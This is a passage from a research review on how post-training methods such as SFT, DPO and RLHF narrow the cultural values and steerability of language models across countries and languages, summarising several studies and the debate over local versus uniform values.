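To look for a cause of the flattening, the researchers listed the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question, then combined the lists for all the questions. A model that uses different neurons for different questions has a long combined list. In most cases, less than 10% of the neurons on the original list remained after fine-tuning. The number of new neurons was less than half the length of the original list in most models, and about a quarter in Qwen2.5, so the lists became much shorter.

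The proposed explanation is that training favours simple solutions, which use few independent patterns of activity and leave little room for cultural detail, though the researchers say their analysis does not prove this. Causation could also run the other way, since a model that has learned one fixed answer per question may need fewer neurons to produce it. A useful control would be to fine-tune the same models on something unrelated, such as mathematics, and see whether the lists changed as much.

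### Changed defaults and lost abilities

A model that stops expressing a view by default may still be able to express it when a user asks. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) measured both the views models express by default and those they can express when asked. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, based on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. Each question has two reasonable answers, one for each end of a dimension, such as planning a trip in detail or leaving it flexible. The researchers trained separate copies of a model toward each end of each dimension, then tested them on new questions, including some about work and family, topics the training had left out.

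They tested each copy in three ways. First, they asked the question without specifying a side, to get the model's default answer. Second, they told the model to answer according to one side, and separately according to the other, and counted a question as "steerable" only if the model followed both instructions. Third, they described one side and asked which answer matched it, to test whether the model could recognize each view.

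SFT had the most extreme effect. In Llama 3.1, it raised the share of default answers on the trained side from 50% to 100%. The share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%, leaving the model almost unable to choose the other side's answer even when directly instructed to.

With DPO, the researchers could change the default and keep most of the model's ability to express other views. They varied β, which here sets the weight of the preferences relative to the penalty for moving away from the starting model. GPT-4.1 mini chose the trained side almost every time at every β tested. More than 80% of the questions remained steerable at a β of 0.5, but fewer than 25% did at 20. Two models with the same default can therefore differ greatly in how well they express other views, and a survey that doesn't instruct them to do so would miss the difference.

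The results for RLHF, which the researchers tested on Llama 3.1, are less clear. The default was 52% on the trained side at a β of 5 and 92% at a β of 1,000. Steerability fell faster at higher values of β in the multiple-choice test, but when the models wrote free answers, those trained at low values of β were the least steerable. The multiple-choice scores are also less reliable here, because by the end of training the models gave the two answer letters a combined probability of only 0.13 to 0.41 on average.

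RLHF can also turn a modest majority into a nearly universal default. The researchers reversed the preferred answer in 25% of the reward model's training questions, as if a quarter of annotators disagreed. At the strongest pressure, the default still reached 93%, about the same as with unanimous annotators. With 45% reversed, it reached 70%. A reward model that scores the majority's answer only slightly higher can almost eliminate the minority's answer. Under the ideal formula for reinforcement learning, a reward difference of Δ multiplies the odds of the preferred answer by exp(β × Δ). If Δ is 0.1 and β is 50, the odds rise 148-fold, so an answer that starts at 50% ends above 99%.

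### Whether the other view can be recovered

SFT had not entirely removed the other view. Llama 3.1 almost never chose that side's lettered option, but it could still argue for that side in free writing. An AI judge rated how well the models' written answers followed an instruction, from 1 (argued for the opposite side) through 4 (neutral) to 7 (followed it fully). Llama 3.1's score fell from 6.28 to 5.12 when it had to argue against its training, which is still above neutral.

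The ability to choose that option also returned quickly. Dierking and colleagues gave the SFT models further training that only required them to say which answer matched a described side. Steerability rose to 95%, while 90% of default answers remained on the trained side. The similar wording of the two tasks may explain part of the recovery, and most of these models gave the answer letters little probability. Still, such a fast recovery makes it more likely that SFT suppressed the ability than erased it.

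Using Pew questions, the researchers trained models toward the majority answers of one group of Americans, such as very liberal Democrats or very conservative Republicans. Recognition of which answer fits a requested view rose from 13% to 33%, but steerability fell from 46% to 31%. The researchers suggest that steering fails mainly because the model no longer recognizes the fitting answer, but that can't be the whole explanation if recognition and steerability can move in opposite directions.

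The paper also proposes a way to prevent a one-sided default. The developer chooses a target, such as an even split between two views, and training penalizes the model for departing from it. For a single prompt, the ideal result is

final share of a view ∝ (share after RLHF)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the target counts. If RLHF would produce a 95–5 split, the target is 50–50 and α is 0.5, the final split is about 81–19. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a model's answers on one cultural dimension closer to the target while the model learned to favour one side of another. Nobody has tried it with languages, but a developer could in principle set a different target for Arabic than for English.

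### English conversations about other countries

Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025), in *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, trained models on conversations instead of survey answers. Llama 3.1 70B wrote both sides of conversations in everyday scenes set in China, Germany, Japan, Mexico or the United Kingdom, such as a mentor and a student discussing research. It also described each speaker's intention, for instance to stay humble toward someone older, as Chinese custom expects. GPT-4 then filtered the conversations, leaving between 69 and 143 per country, all in English.

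The researchers trained seven assistants with up to 8 billion parameters on this material. They tested them on 44 WVS questions about social values and norms, using descriptions of 1,000 real respondents from each country. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct answers rose from 31.6% to 39.7%, and the distance to the human distribution, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, fell from 0.60 to 0.51. The distance also fell in five other models, often by a small amount, but rose slightly in Qwen2.5 7B.

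Two comparisons suggest that the social behaviour in the conversations mattered. Training Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems reduced the distance only to between 0.58 and 0.59. Conversations about facts from Wikipedia, or about a country's food, holidays and music, did not reduce it. This fits the distinction between cultural content and values. But the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers, so some of the improvement may have come from the role-play training making the models more willing to answer.

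In the test most relevant to language gaps, the researchers translated the survey and prompts into the main languages of China, Germany, Japan and Mexico, and tested six multilingual models. Training in English improved the average match with people's answers in this test too. Even Qwen2.5 7B, which had not improved in English, improved slightly, by 1.4 points in accuracy.

English data can therefore express the values of countries where English isn't the main language. For example, an English conversation can show how a younger colleague in Suzhou treats an older one. A model that represents English and Chinese in similar ways can then use what it learned from that conversation when it answers in Chinese. Text in other languages can also express the values of English-speaking countries, as with the prompts that Sahu and colleagues translated from English.

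This result has three limits. The prompts described a respondent from a named country, so they tested how well a model could imitate that person in Chinese or German, not what it answers without being told whom to imitate. The paper also averages the results across languages, which could hide a loss in one of them. Finally, the conversations came from an American-made model, so they show how that model portrays other societies. When people from each country checked a sample, they accepted 92% of the culture-specific intentions for Japan but only 61% of those for Germany.

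### Country preferences in PLURAL

Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, based their training data on real people's answers to the Integrated Values Survey, which combines the WVS with its European counterpart and covers 92 countries. They drew 100 representative respondents from each of 20 countries and kept only the questions about how people should behave or what is worth pursuing. AI models then turned each person's answers into requests for advice, each paired with two replies, one that fits the person's values and one that argues for a different view. This produced about 500,000 pairs of replies, all in English, with the wide value gap that Bhatia and colleagues found to be missing from ordinary preference data.

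The researchers used DPO to train a separate version of Llama 3.1 8B for each of five countries: India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They tested the models with a different framework, GLOBE, which describes societies on nine dimensions, such as assertiveness and power distance, using a survey of about 17,300 middle managers. The models gave advice on 900 dilemmas, such as whether bonuses should be equal or depend on merit, and GPT-5 Mini rated the replies from 1 to 7. A model's error is the average difference between the ratings of its replies and the country's scores.

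Training reduced the error by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%. The dilemmas and dimensions were new, so the models had learned more than the answers to particular survey questions. In a blind comparison, people from India, Brazil and Japan judged the trained model's reply more typical of their country 66% of the time. The result for Brazil (58%) could be due to chance. The judges saw only the dilemmas on which the two models' ratings differed most.

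However, the five trained models were much more alike than the countries. The average distance was 0.494 between two countries and 0.089 between two trained models, or 18% as much. Agarwal and colleagues show that the data is not the main reason. A simple classifier identified which of the five countries a respondent came from with 78% accuracy using the training pairs written for that person, compared with 89% using the original survey answers and 20% by chance. When they replaced DPO with SFT on the same data, the models kept 23% of the variation after one pass and 30% after two.

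Most of the improvement was probably common to all five countries. The Indian model's error fell by 0.361, from 1.304 to 0.943. If the other four models differed from it by the typical 0.089, each would have reduced the error for India by at least 0.27, about three quarters as much, without any Indian data. The remaining error is also nearly twice the average distance between two countries, so the AI judge's ratings and the managers' answers may not be on quite the same scale. That would make the exact percentages less meaningful.

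DPO kept less variation than SFT. Similarly, *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (Murthy, Ullman and Hu, 2025) found that models trained with human or AI feedback generally showed less diversity in simulated populations than versions with only instruction tuning. In Tülu 3, however, nearly all of the loss of diversity occurred during SFT.

### A public recipe for testing post-training

To study how ordinary post-training affects language gaps, researchers need a multilingual base model, copies saved at each stage of post-training, and the training data. Apertus, a family of models from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the national supercomputing centre, offers all three. *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version was trained on text in more than 1,000 languages. For version 1.5, the project has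 published the base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, copies from the main stages of post-training, the full SFT mixture and the preference data.

The base-to-chat comparisons by Ryan and colleagues, Ziaei, and Bladon and Bent did not include Apertus. Xu and colleagues report that the 8-billion-parameter assistant outscores similar fully open models on cultural benchmarks, but those scores do not show whether its moral answers in different languages have converged. Researchers could ask the base model and the assistant the same moral questions in several languages, then search the SFT mixture for examples that might explain any change.

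The smaller model's last stage of training is based on the Apertus charter, a published statement of the principles that should guide the models. The project also released the version from just before this stage, so researchers could compare the two to measure how training on a single set of principles changes answers in each language.

### Local values or the same values everywhere

It's not clear that developers should preserve every difference between languages, even if they could. Agarwal and colleagues argue that models which mostly reflect Western values harm other users, for example by making the values people express in their writing more alike. They write that a model that ignores what is common in a country may flatten meaningful differences. On this view, a model advising a user in Japan about caring for elderly parents should not rely on American assumptions.

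But they also warn that a model that always gives the typical view of a user's country may stereotype its people. If 60% of a population holds a view, a model that expresses it to everyone misrepresents the other 40%. Zhang and colleagues have the same concern about training that makes a model match a country better on average but represent people outside the majority less well. The risk is greater when the only clue to the user's country is the language of the question, because a language like Arabic is spoken in many countries.

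Local values can also conflict with equality. The PLURAL models hardly changed on gender egalitarianism, and the researchers suspect that the original model's safety training limited the change. Matching some countries more closely could require a model to say that men have a greater right to jobs than women. PLURAL includes arguments for such views when respondents held them, because its creators chose not to impose their own values on the data. They leave open whether a model that repeats these views represents a culture faithfully or reproduces a harmful bias.

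One argument for uniform values is reliability. Dierking and colleagues point out that post-training is meant to narrow a model's behaviour so that it reliably gives desirable answers and rarely gives undesirable ones. They also consider a single default useful when a model knows nothing about its user. A model with the same values in every language would give a woman the same advice about her right to work whether she asked in Arabic or English.

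Someone still has to choose those common values. Apertus aims to serve many languages and cultures, but its developers say Swiss and European ethical and regulatory standards guide their work. Publishing the charter lets people elsewhere see and criticize these choices, though it doesn't make the choices neutral.

Dierking and colleagues favour a compromise in which a model has a default but changes its answer once it learns what a user wants, for example by suggesting vegan recipes to a vegan. This only works if the model can still express other views after post-training, and their own experiments show that sometimes it can't. They add that following a stated principle is easier than working out which principles apply, which a model usually has to do because users seldom state theirs.
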